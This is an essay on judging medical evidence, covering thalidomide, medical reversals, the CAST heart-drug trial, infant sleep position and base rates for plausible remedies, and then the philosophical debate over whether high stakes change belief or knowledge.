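In May 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride delivered two babies, three weeks apart, with severe internal and external damage. Both died within days. According to EDSITEment, a website for teachers, he had seen nothing so bad in seven years of delivering babies. He came to suspect thalidomide, a sedative he had prescribed freely for morning sickness.

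McBride (1961) reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, a letter to The Lancet only a few sentences long. The usual rate of abnormalities was about 1.5%. He ended by asking whether other doctors had seen the same thing. If a doctor had given thalidomide to 20 pregnant women and four had affected babies, the likelihood ratio for a rate of 20% against one of 1.5% would be more than 1,000, by my calculation. Even this is too low, since doctors had almost never seen limbs so badly formed.

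Meanwhile the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz was tracing the mothers of affected babies. Sydney University Press reports that 41 of the 46 he found had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, and that West Germany had thousands of such babies while East Germany had none. Lenz also identified the most dangerous weeks of pregnancy and compared the rate of defects with that in the general population, according to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*. By then the evidence against thalidomide was more than anecdotal. Companies began withdrawing the drug in November 1961, but *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* gives estimates of more than 10,000 affected children.

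Before then, doctors had been reassured by the kind of evidence they usually rank above anecdotes. Routine tests on rodents had found thalidomide harmless, and most doctors believed the placenta would keep drugs away from the baby.

But McBride and Lenz could see the harm only because it was so unusual. If thalidomide had made a common heart defect twice as frequent, it might have stayed on sale for years. McBride's later career also shows the danger of trusting someone because of one famous success. He claimed that another drug, Debendox, caused birth defects, was accused of scientific fraud over that claim, and lost his medical registration for a time.

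### Are anecdotes better evidence of harm than of benefit?

Edzard Ernst, a professor who has spent much of his career testing alternative medicine, has warned that neck manipulation by chiropractors can cause strokes. A chiropractor accused him of a double standard for giving weight to anecdotes about strokes while dismissing chiropractors' anecdotes about helping children. Ernst answered that anecdotes are often the only evidence we have about patient safety.

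That is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't make them any more accurate. The chiropractor is right that the same test should apply to both kinds of story. We should ask how often the event would have happened anyway, and how the report reached us. Strokes are rare in young people, so one that happens minutes after a manipulation is good evidence of harm, though not conclusive, since someone whose neck hurts because an artery is already tearing might well go to a chiropractor. A child sleeping better a month after treatment is weak evidence of benefit, because children's sleep often improves anyway.

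Anecdotes of harm pass this test more often than anecdotes of benefit, because people take remedies for problems that tend to get better anyway, while the worst side effects are events that would seldom happen to them otherwise. A patient or parent can sometimes recognise such a harm before any doctor does. The mother of a young woman with a rare vaginal tumour suggested that the cause might be diethylstilboestrol, a drug she had taken while pregnant two decades earlier. There are exceptions to this pattern, such as the bead in the nostril, which was an excellent anecdote of benefit, and the muscle aches of people on statins, which were poor anecdotes of harm.

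Reports of harm are selective too. If a million people start a drug, and one adult in a thousand gets a certain disease each year, about 19 of them will get it within a week of starting even if the drug is harmless. Some of those 19 may write to a newspaper, while the rest of the million have no such illness to report. De Barra suggests that people's readiness to pass on bad news may help explain why some think so badly of vaccines.

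Stories of harm often deserve a quicker response, but only when people lose little by avoiding the suspected cause. A man at high risk of a heart attack, for example, may lose a lot if he stops taking statins because of a weak rumour.

### How people weigh stories against numbers

In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Borgida and Nisbett found that students choosing courses followed the recommendations of a few other students and largely ignored the average ratings given by hundreds. Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021), in *When and why do people act on flawed science?*, review this and later work, including a 2016 experiment in which readers were less likely to notice errors in a study when an anecdote came with it.

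Their own results were less clear. They gave 87 undergraduates two invented news articles, one about exercising while learning a language and one about keeping classrooms tidy. Both articles described a badly flawed study, and one of the two that each student read also included a story about a child the method would suit. On a five-point scale, students rated the articles with a story slightly more persuasive (3.29 against 2.93), but said they were no more likely to use the method (3.62 against 3.60). Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on persuasion, but there is little sign that one story changed what students would do.

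The students' prior beliefs mattered more. They were more willing to tidy a classroom than to add exercise to lessons, although they had rated the evidence for tidiness as weaker. A second experiment, which also covered virtual reality and napping at school, again found that participants favored plausible ideas and gave too little weight to the quality of the evidence.

The students were using something like a base rate, which is reasonable when the studies are bad. But an idea may seem plausible only because people have often repeated it. Michal and colleagues mention a survey in which 90% of people believed that pupils learn better when teachers match lessons to each pupil's preferred "learning style", an idea with virtually no evidence behind it. Whether plausibility deserves so much trust depends on how often plausible ideas have worked when tested.

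## What happened when untested practices were tested

In 1997 Iain Chalmers, a founder of Cochrane, asked in a letter to the BMJ how likely a proposed new treatment is to beat the established one. Someone who expects one in ten to win has more reason to distrust a remedy that merely sounds plausible, and to wait for a trial, than someone who expects nine in ten to win. The University of South Florida (2012) reported that a review Chalmers helped to write answered his question fifteen years later.

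*New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) covers 743 trials with 297,744 patients. Because published trials over-represent successes, the review included only complete series of trials that researchers had registered by the time the trials began. Four series qualified, all publicly funded: two in cancer, one in neurology and one across several diseases. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. On average, the new treatments reduced each trial's primary outcome by about 9% and deaths by about 5%. The success rate had not changed in half a century.

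The figure is close to half partly because of the rules for running trials. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if they don't know which is better, so the figure leaves out ideas that seemed certain to succeed or fail and covers only those good enough to leave specialists unsure. It also covers less than 1% of all randomised trials, and none that companies paid for.

Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, looked at 1,567 treatments that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. A treatment can do some good without beating usual care. The review found high-quality evidence of benefit for 87 treatments (5.6%). Most of the others lacked good evidence, so 94% is not the failure rate. Of the 158 treatments with high-quality evidence on their main outcome, for or against, reviewers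 judged 87 (55%) effective. Researchers had measured harms for 577 treatments and found a statistically significant harm for 127 (22%).

Ideas outside medicine have done no better. In the gym experiment, fewer than half of the scientists' programmes measurably raised visits, and few had a lasting effect. Trying things is still worthwhile when most of them fail. Glasziou's *Most innovations are not advances* describes a long series of trials for a disease that nobody survived at first. Most showed no improvement, but some did, and over three decades survival rose from 0% to more than 80%.

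### When researchers test what doctors already do

Doctors often adopt a practice before researchers test it. If researchers then find that it is no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before, the finding is called a medical reversal.

*A decade of reversal* (2013) reviewed the articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 were inconclusive. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues reviewed 3,017 randomised trials published between 2003 and 2017 and found 396 reversals. That is 13% of all the trials, but 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The other 1,373 tested new treatments.

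Many of the reversed practices had a sensible rationale. Stroke patients wore tight stockings to prevent blood clots. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings got clots, compared with 10.5% of those without them, and complications were four times as common with the stockings. A machine can press on a patient's chest more steadily than a tired paramedic, but only 3.1% of cardiac arrest patients left hospital with good brain function after machine compressions, compared with 7.5% after compressions by hand. People on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg with a wearable fitness tracker and 5.9 kg without one.

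Other reversals are less certain, because a trial that misses statistical significance can count as one. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In the trial they cite, women in the mammogram group had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the data were compatible with anything from a third fewer to 4% more, so the trial did not settle whether screening reduces these deaths. The researchers checked each reversal against later systematic reviews, which confirmed 53% of them and were inconclusive about 28%. The rest had no review. If we count only the confirmed reversals, the share of tested practices that failed drops from 24% to about 13%.

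### Drugs that steadied the heart and killed the patient

Useless practices usually waste money and effort, but plausible ones can also kill patients. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. These beats sometimes turn into a chaotic rhythm that soon causes death. Large studies linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to abnormal rhythms, according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021). Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would save lives and prescribed them widely.

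Trials of the drugs had looked only at whether they reduced abnormal rhythms. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. In an earlier trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in 1980, nine of the 49 patients who received it died, compared with one in the placebo group. The investigators attributed this to chance, and the results were not published until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. If the groups were the same size and the drug was harmless, nine or more of the ten deaths would fall in the drug group only about 1% of the time.

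Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and still had frequent extra beats. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed the beats in each patient, then assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo. They stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. After ten months on average, 63 of the patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of those on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs to abnormal rhythms, against 16 on placebo.

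Doctors could hardly have discovered this from clinical experience. The drug had visibly done what it was meant to do in every patient in the trial, and a doctor who looked at the heart tracing would have felt reassured.

Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Testing Treatments cites an estimate of tens of thousands of early deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) tested such claims against national figures. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise when flecainide and encainide came on the market in 1986 and 1987, and no sudden drop when sales of drugs of their type fell by 75% after CAST. The paper concluded that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have shown up. But it also found that total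 sales of this wider family of drugs did not grow when the new ones arrived. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, switching to the new ones would not have changed the death rate. The figures are good evidence that the new drugs didn't add thousands of deaths a year, but they don't show how many deaths the whole family was causing.

The theory behind the drugs was also less secure than it looked. Leefmann, drawing on work by Bennett Holman, reports that even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment. When experts met to decide what evidence the drugs needed for approval, the chairman, whom drug companies supported, prevented discussion of the doubts. Companies then published the same favourable studies several times. Doctors who found the theory plausible because everyone seemed to accept it were partly responding to marketing.

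After CAST, some doctors may have become too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they applied CAST's results to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial did not include.

### Babies on their fronts

In 1944 the New York pathologist Abramson noticed that about two-thirds of the babies who seemed to have suffocated lay face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. The state began a campaign against front sleeping. In response, the paediatrician Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended.

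Doctors then began to recommend that babies sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock advised laying babies on their backs in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care, some of which recommended front sleeping as late as 1988. Sudden infant death syndrome is the sudden, unexplained death of a baby.

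By 1970 researchers had published two studies comparing babies who died suddenly with healthy ones. Gilbert and colleagues later pooled them, which nobody had done at the time, and found that the odds of sudden death were about three times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs. The data were compatible with odds anywhere from 15% higher to more than seven times as high. No new study of sleeping position appeared for the next 16 years, although several teams were collecting relevant data.

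Parents and doctors had little chance of noticing the danger. Suppose that one in 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs dies suddenly, and three in 1,000 who sleep on their fronts. Then 997 of every 1,000 front-sleepers will be fine. A paediatrician who advised 1,000 families to lay their babies on their fronts to sleep would see two extra deaths, spread over years, with nothing to link them to her advice.

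While parents were being advised to put babies to sleep on their fronts, studies understated the danger. Careful parents tended to follow the advice, and their babies were at lower risk for other reasons. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect, and it could make almost any fashionable remedy look safer than it is. In studies from before the advice changed, babies who slept on their fronts had roughly three times the odds of death, but in later studies they had almost seven times the odds. The later figure may be too high, since by then the parents who still put babies to sleep on their fronts were often those whose babies faced other risks.

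Researchers in the English county of Avon began advising parents around 1990 not to put babies to sleep on their fronts. They recalled on the Bristol Health Partners website that doctors and the public were hostile and that letters to The Times accused them of irresponsibility. Britain launched its national "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. As parents in many countries stopped laying babies on their fronts, sudden infant deaths fell by 50–70%.

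Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. These figures are rough because they assume that, without the advice, the rate of sudden infant death would have stayed at its level in the year after the British campaign against front sleeping. But deaths fell so far and so fast when the advice changed that there is little doubt it had killed a great many babies.

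Nobody ever ran a randomised trial of infant sleeping position. The case counts against acting on a plausible theory, but it also shows that doctors can be right to act without a trial, since observational studies were enough to justify the change in advice that saved many lives.

### The parachute argument

Some treatments work so obviously that nobody needs a formal study. Smith and Pell made this point in a spoof review in the BMJ in 2003. They searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. *Clinical Animal Behaviour* quotes their suggestion that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine organise and join a "double blind, randomised, placebo controlled, crossover trial of the parachute".

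In 2018 Yeh and colleagues asked 92 people to join a satirical trial of jumping from an aircraft with or without a parachute. The 23 who agreed did so because the aircraft was parked on the ground, and parachutes made no difference to their rate of injury. Real trials can have a similar weakness. If doctors won't enrol the patients they are sure will benefit, a trial may include only people who don't need the treatment. In *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, Xu and Prasad (2022) note that defenders of stents for narrowed kidney arteries explain the failed trials this way, but reply that no randomised trial has shown a benefit in any group of patients.

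Doctors who call their own treatment a parachute are often wrong. Hayes and colleagues (2018) searched the articles that cited Smith and Pell and found 35 medical practices that their defenders compared to parachutes. Researchers had completed trials of 16 of them. Six worked, five didn't and five had mixed results. Xu and Prasad continued the search in articles from 2016 to 2020 and found 21 more, of which researchers had tested 14. Five worked, seven didn't and two had mixed results. Across both searches, 11 of the 30 tested practices (37%) clearly worked.

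The practices that failed when tested included vitamin D for critically ill patients and hydroxychloroquine for Covid. A repair for leaking heart valves was among the successes. It cut the rate of hospital admissions from 67.9% to 35.8%, a large benefit but much smaller than that of wearing a parachute when jumping from a plane.

Xu and Prasad are sometimes too quick to call a claim refuted. One article defended scanning critically ill patients, and the trial they set against it compared an immediate scan of the whole body with conventional imaging and selective scans. It didn't test whether to scan patients at all. Their method also leaves out the practices most likely to be as clearly beneficial as parachutes, which doctors would be reluctant to withhold for the sake of a trial. For example, Hayes and colleagues found no trials of ventilators for patients with acute lung injury or of surgery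 for acute bleeding between the skull and the brain.

New treatments occasionally show very large effects in small early studies. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for one type of rectal cancer. All of the first 12 patients had a complete response, and none had gone on to the usual surgery or chemoradiotherapy. If the drug had this effect on only half of such patients, the chance of seeing it in all 12 would be about 1 in 4,000. Twelve patients can't show how many will relapse years later, but someone with this cancer would have good reason to want the drug before anyone completed a randomised trial.

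### Which practices researchers choose to test

The counts look fairly consistent, but they measure different things, and each leaves something out.

| What researchers counted | Did well | Did not | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatments in 743 publicly funded trials | Slightly over half | Slightly under half | Djulbegovic and colleagues |
| 158 treatments with high-quality evidence | 55% | 45%, including unclear results | Howick and colleagues |
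| 363 tests of established practices in one journal | 38% | 40% | *A decade of reversal* |
| 1,644 trials of established practices in three journals | 76%, including unclear results | 24% | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
| 30 practices that doctors compared to parachutes | 37% | 40% | Hayes and colleagues; Xu and Prasad |

The reversal figures probably overstate how much of ordinary medicine is useless, because researchers are more likely to test a practice when they already doubt it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless. If researchers test 60 of those 100 but only 90 of the 900 useful ones, then 60 of their 150 tests (40%) will contradict the practice, although only 10% of all the practices are useless. We can't conclude from a reversal rate of 40% that 40% of untested practices are useless.

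Journal editors may also distort the picture by preferring to publish surprising results. Of the 981 articles about new practices in *A decade of reversal*, 756 (77%) reported that the new practice was better. Djulbegovic and colleagues, who used complete series of trials, found this in only slightly more than half. The comparison is rough because not all the articles were randomised trials, but much of the gap probably comes from which results appear in a leading journal.

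A company has little reason to find out that a product doctors already use is worthless. Industry alone funded only 9% of the studies that led to reversals in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' count, although it funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials in a similar period. Some useless practices may remain in use because nobody with money wants to test them.

The most important bias for someone with an untested remedy is that only promising ideas reach large trials. By then, a treatment has usually been through laboratory work and small studies in patients, and a committee has judged the trial worth the money. A neighbour's herbal tea has been through none of this, so its chances are surely lower than those of the treatments in the table.

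### A starting credence for a plausible remedy

A remedy that merely sounds plausible should therefore be given at most about a 50% chance of working. Even treatments that specialists thought too obvious to need a trial clearly passed only 37% of the time when tested. A remedy supported only by a sensible-sounding reason should start lower, and 10% to 25% seems a fair estimate of the chance that it helps noticeably. No study has measured this directly, and another reader of the same figures might reasonably say 5% or 30%, but not 80%.

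Some remedies need a different starting estimate of the chance that they work. A close relative of a proven treatment, such as a similar drug for the same illness, may start at about 50%. A remedy that could work only if much of chemistry were wrong, such as homeopathy, should start far below 10%. If friends' stories suggest a large benefit, the estimate still has to shrink towards the base rate, as with the herbal tablets for back pain.

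A remedy can do harm as well as work or do nothing, so the chance of harm needs its own estimate. People who ask "what have I got to lose?" usually overlook this. In the trials that Djulbegovic and colleagues reviewed, new treatments did worse than established ones almost as often as they did better, and by similar amounts. Howick and colleagues found significant harm in 22% of the treatments where harm was measured. That rate may not apply to something as mild as weak tea, but anything strong enough to change how the body works can also harm it, as the heart drugs did.

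Under the action threshold formula, someone who thinks a remedy has a 10% chance of working should try it only if the possible gain is more than nine times the possible harm. At 25%, the gain must be more than three times the harm, and at 50%, it only has to be larger. A drug that people must take for years to prevent something rare usually doesn't meet this threshold, because each person's possible gain is small and they can't tell whether the drug is helping them.

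Spock may have been about 25% confident that front sleeping prevented choking. For a single family in 1956, following his advice would have been a reasonable guess. But millions of babies slept on their fronts over the next three decades, so even a small chance that the advice was killing some of them justified a few more studies like the two published by 1970.

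## Whether high stakes change belief or only action

Spock's advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts needed more checking because so many were at risk. Philosophers disagree about whether the number at risk also changed what he was entitled to believe, or to say he knew.

Some think belief should follow the evidence alone, and stakes matter only when we act. Others think stakes partly determine when a scientist may accept a hypothesis, or even whether a person knows something. The dispute matters to anyone who passes on an untested claim, because the next person to hear it may have much more to lose.

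### Belief that follows the evidence alone

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The man is 80% confident that the ice will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, he should skate, because the expected result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But suppose he is alone and miles from help, so that falling in would be 100 times as bad as skating would be good. The expected result is then 0.8 − 20 = −19.2, and he should stay off. His evidence about the ice is the same, so he should still be 80% confident that it will hold.

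On one view, stakes affect how confident we must be before acting, but not what we should believe. The part about belief is evidentialism, the view that we should believe a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. This separation of action from belief fits Clifford's remark that we may act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief.

Evidentialists can explain why people often seem less sure than they are when the stakes are high. Jeffrey points out that a man of moderate means who is 80% sure the ice will hold should happily bet $1 on it at even odds, but not $1,000. He is just as sure in both cases, but he can't afford to lose $1,000. Jeffrey compares betting odds to a mercury thermometer, which is accurate only within a certain range. Likewise, a mother who won't give her baby a herbal tea may be as confident as her neighbour that the tea is harmless.

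Hope works in the same way. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates is unsure whether we can gain knowledge by inquiry, but he is ready to fight for the idea that we should try. Jeffrey sets the value of knowledge at 1,000 and the loss from wasted effort at 1. With those values, inquiry is rational even if the chance of success is only one in a thousand. Jeffrey thinks that "faith" in such arguments, including Pascal's wager on God, means committing to a course of action, not intellectually accepting that the claim is true. James would have disagreed, since he measured belief by willingness to act.

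Evidentialists still have to explain how much evidence is enough for plain belief, as opposed to a credence. David Owens argues that evidence alone can't settle this, so the believer's needs and interests must help. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, also reject evidentialism, but point out that Owens gives no rule for how much evidence a particular set of interests requires.

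*Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* offers evidentialists a reply. A person believes something outright only if they are confident enough to act on it. High stakes can therefore prevent outright belief, but the evidence alone still determines whether the belief would be justified. The philosopher Richard Foley separates rational belief, which aims only at accuracy, from responsible belief, which also takes account of the person's other goals and limited time. When a claim is important, we need to check more before we can responsibly believe it, but its importance doesn't change how strongly the evidence supports it.

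### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Scientists usually conclude that a drug is safe or that it isn't, without giving a credence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't do this without judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. We should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we can be much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

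Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner knew that scientists also make value judgements when they choose what to study, but his opponents could say that those choices come before the science starts, whereas deciding when the evidence is good enough is part of the science. Anyone who uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance has accepted a certain risk of error, whether or not they thought about it. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

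Jeffrey accepted that scientists would have to make value judgements if their job were to accept hypotheses, and concluded that accepting hypotheses isn't their job. In his example, scientists have sampled a batch of polio vaccine and found no live virus. Rudner would say that they need a high probability that the whole batch is safe before they accept that it is. But how high depends on what the vaccine is for, and scientists can't tell from the hypothesis whether a doctor will inject it into children or a vet will inject it into pet monkeys.

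Suppose the tests make it 99% probable that the batch of vaccine is safe. A vet treating monkeys might accept 95%, while a doctor treating children would want at least 99.99% (these figures are invented). If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the doctor may use a vaccine she should have refused. Rejecting the hypothesis may lead the vet to throw away a vaccine that was safe enough for his purposes. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to report the 99% probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

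Rudner had already answered this proposal in 1953. A scientist who reports that the probability is 99% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 99%. She has had to decide that her evidence for that figure was good enough, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble science as we know it. Textbooks, for example, state the laws of electromagnetism without saying how probable they are.

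Jeffrey is right about belief, because someone can be 80% sure that the ice will hold without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But Rudner is right about reporting, which scientists can do too hastily. A doctor who estimates from a few case reports that a herb damages the liver of one user in 100 has to decide when to stop looking for more cases, and she should look longer if many people will rely on her figure. Stopping too early usually does less damage if she reports a figure than if she reports a flat verdict. If the true rate is one in 50, a reader told one in 100 can still make a fairly sensible decision, while a reader told "safe" may never think about the risk.

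Scientists can't always report a probability, because the people they advise may want something simpler. A panel that uses GRADE must choose one of four levels of certainty, and where it draws the line between two of them can affect how patients are treated. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas likewise holds that values can't be completely excluded even from the justification of scientific claims.

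### Can higher stakes take away knowledge?

Some philosophers think stakes affect more than what we accept or report. In their best-known example, from Keith DeRose, Bob and his wife want to pay some money into their bank, but when they drive past on a Friday afternoon they see long queues. In one version, they are in no hurry, so Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife says the bank may be closed then, and he answers, "I know the bank will be open", because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the other version, they have written a large and important cheque that the bank will refuse unless the money is in their account by Monday morning. Bob remembers the same visit and gives the same answer.

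Many philosophers think Bob knows the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second. If so, whether he knows depends partly on what he stands to lose. This view is called pragmatic encroachment, and its best-known defenders are Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. They admit that intuitions about such stories don't prove it, so they argue for it from the link between knowing something and being entitled to act on it.

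Their own example is about a train. A stranger on the platform tells you that the train stops in Foxboro, because someone told him so when he bought his ticket. If you are on holiday and hardly care, you seem to know that it stops there. But suppose your career depends on reaching Foxboro. Applied to this case, the argument goes as follows:

1. If you know that the train stops in Foxboro, and you know that boarding is the best thing you can do if it does, then you know that boarding is the best thing you can do.
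2. If you know that boarding is the best thing you can do, then it is rational for you to board.
3. So if you know that the train stops in Foxboro, it is rational for you to act as if it does.
4. People can know things without being completely certain of them.
5. When you are less than certain of something, higher stakes can make it irrational to act as if it were true, even though your evidence is the same.
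6. So higher stakes can take away knowledge, even though your evidence is the same.

Step 1 only requires that we can come to know things by simple deduction. Step 4 is hard to deny, because if knowledge required certainty we would know almost nothing. Fantl and McGrath (2012), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, illustrate step 5 with a bet about what day it is. On a Tuesday, we ordinarily know that it is Tuesday, but it would be foolish to take a bet that pays one euro if it is Tuesday and ends the world if it isn't.

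In *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, Fantl and McGrath support the link between knowledge and action with examples of how people talk. A man who drives home without stopping for yams on the night before Thanksgiving defends himself by saying, "I know we have them at home." A daughter misses work on a very hot day to check her father's air conditioner, and he objects that she knew he would turn it on. Her best defence is that she didn't know, because he sometimes forgets. If knowing something didn't entitle people to act on it, it would be hard to see why such remarks count as a defence or a criticism.

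### Knowing something and checking it anyway

The best reply is to reject step 2. A surgeon may know that she has to remove the left kidney and still look at the patient's chart before she cuts. Suppose she is 99.9% sure, that starting at once would save a minute, and that removing the wrong kidney would be 100,000 times as bad as losing the minute. The expected value of starting at once is then 0.999 − 100, or about −99 minutes, so she should check. Her need to check doesn't seem to show that she lacks knowledge of which kidney to remove.

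According to this reply, the mistake in step 2 is to confuse the best actual result with the best expected result. If the surgeon is right about the kidney, starting at once will have the best result, and she may know that it will. But she isn't certain, so she also has to consider what would happen if she were wrong. Fantl and McGrath say in step 4 that knowledge doesn't require certainty, which is why someone can know which act would turn out best and still have good reason not to do it.

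Fantl and McGrath discuss the surgeon, an example they adapt from the philosopher Jessica Brown. They think that a person who says "it's the left kidney, but I'll check the chart in case it's not" is undecided about whether to rely on the claim. If she had the claim as a reason to go ahead, she could weigh it against the risk. But nobody says, "There's a serious risk that it isn't the left kidney, but on the other hand it is the left kidney, so which matters more?" They conclude that when the risk is a reason to check, a person can't also have the claim as a reason to go ahead.

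Another explanation for why this sounds so odd is that it counts the same evidence twice. "It's the left kidney" is a rounded version of "it's 99.9% likely to be the left kidney", and the speaker is weighing that rounded version against the remaining 0.1%. A person who has begun to think about the risk should stop relying on the rounded version, but that doesn't mean she has stopped knowing it. McGrath himself examines a related reply in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, on which whatever we know can be a reason for action, but something else can defeat that reason. *Pragmatics without Pragmatism* answers Fantl and McGrath by defending the idea that such remarks sound odd because of what they suggest in conversation.

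Pragmatic encroachment also has strange consequences. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne imagine a man, Jones, with so much at stake that he doesn't know the bank will be open on Saturday, and he should queue on Friday. He then learns that queuing on Friday would make him miss his son's birthday party, so waiting until Saturday becomes worth the risk. It would be bizarre if learning the date of a party let him know when the bank is open. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019), Fantl and McGrath reply that even if waiting is now Jones's best gamble, he still couldn't treat the Saturday opening as settled, so they don't have to say that he knows the bank will be open.

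Fantl and McGrath accept that a traveller may stop knowing where a train goes when she hears that she has an important interview there, and may know it again when the interviewer cancels. They compare her to someone who stops knowing that a politician is honest when hackers release incriminating emails, and knows it again when the emails turn out to be forged. Both regain their knowledge quickly, but the forgery is evidence about the politician, while the cancelled interview gives the traveller no evidence about the train. Fantl and McGrath say they accept pragmatic encroachment reluctantly, because they know of no adequate defence of the view that knowledge requires certainty.

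### What people say when the stakes go up

DeRose claims that the best evidence for his own view, contextualism, comes from how ordinary people use the word "know". Contextualists think that a person needs more evidence to count as "knowing" something in some conversations than in others. On this view, Bob would not have enough evidence to count as "knowing" in the second version of the bank story. Blome-Tillmann, in *Impurism, Pragmatic Encroachment, and the Argument from Principles*, objects that Fantl and McGrath's kind of argument works only if contextualism is false.

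Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, told the story of Bob to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Each person read one version, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 3,530 who understood how important the deposit was. More than four in five said that Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" was true. The stakes made a statistically significant difference at only three sites (in Spain, the UK and Japan), and the difference there was small.

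People sometimes say that a character in a story "knows" something when they mean only that it seems true to him. The researchers therefore also asked whether Bob knew that the bank would be open or only thought he knew. This time 63% said he knew when little was at stake, and 58% said so when a lot was. The five-point gap was statistically significant but much smaller than philosophers had expected.

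The philosopher Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student called Peter had to proofread his paper before he knew that it contained no typos. The typical answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal. But later researchers found the same effect when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". The answers therefore seem to reflect how carefully people think Peter ought to check, and to be weak evidence about knowledge.

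Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both methods with 17 populations across 11 countries and 14 languages. They found no effect of stakes when people judged whether someone with fixed evidence knew something, but they found one when people said how much evidence the person should gather. They conclude that people's beliefs about when to say that someone knows something differ from when they actually say it. An evidentialist could explain the results more simply by saying that more checking is worthwhile when a mistake would be worse, whatever the person already knows.

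The strongest evidence that stakes matter comes from asking people whether they stand by what they have said. In 2025, Shurakov's *The Stakes Effect* repeated and extended one such experiment. People imagined telling a colleague, Peter, that they knew the bank would be open on Saturday because they had been there on a Saturday three weeks before. They then imagined a call from their partner. Some heard only about a sick child and dinner, others that it would be a disaster if the money arrived late, and others about a sign suggesting that the bank no longer opened on Saturdays. Peter then asked whether they stood by their claim.

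| Whose knowledge the claim was about | Withdrew after an ordinary call | Withdrew after the stakes rose | Withdrew after contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Peter's | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Their own, if they had first chosen to say "I know" | 6% | 43% | 95% |

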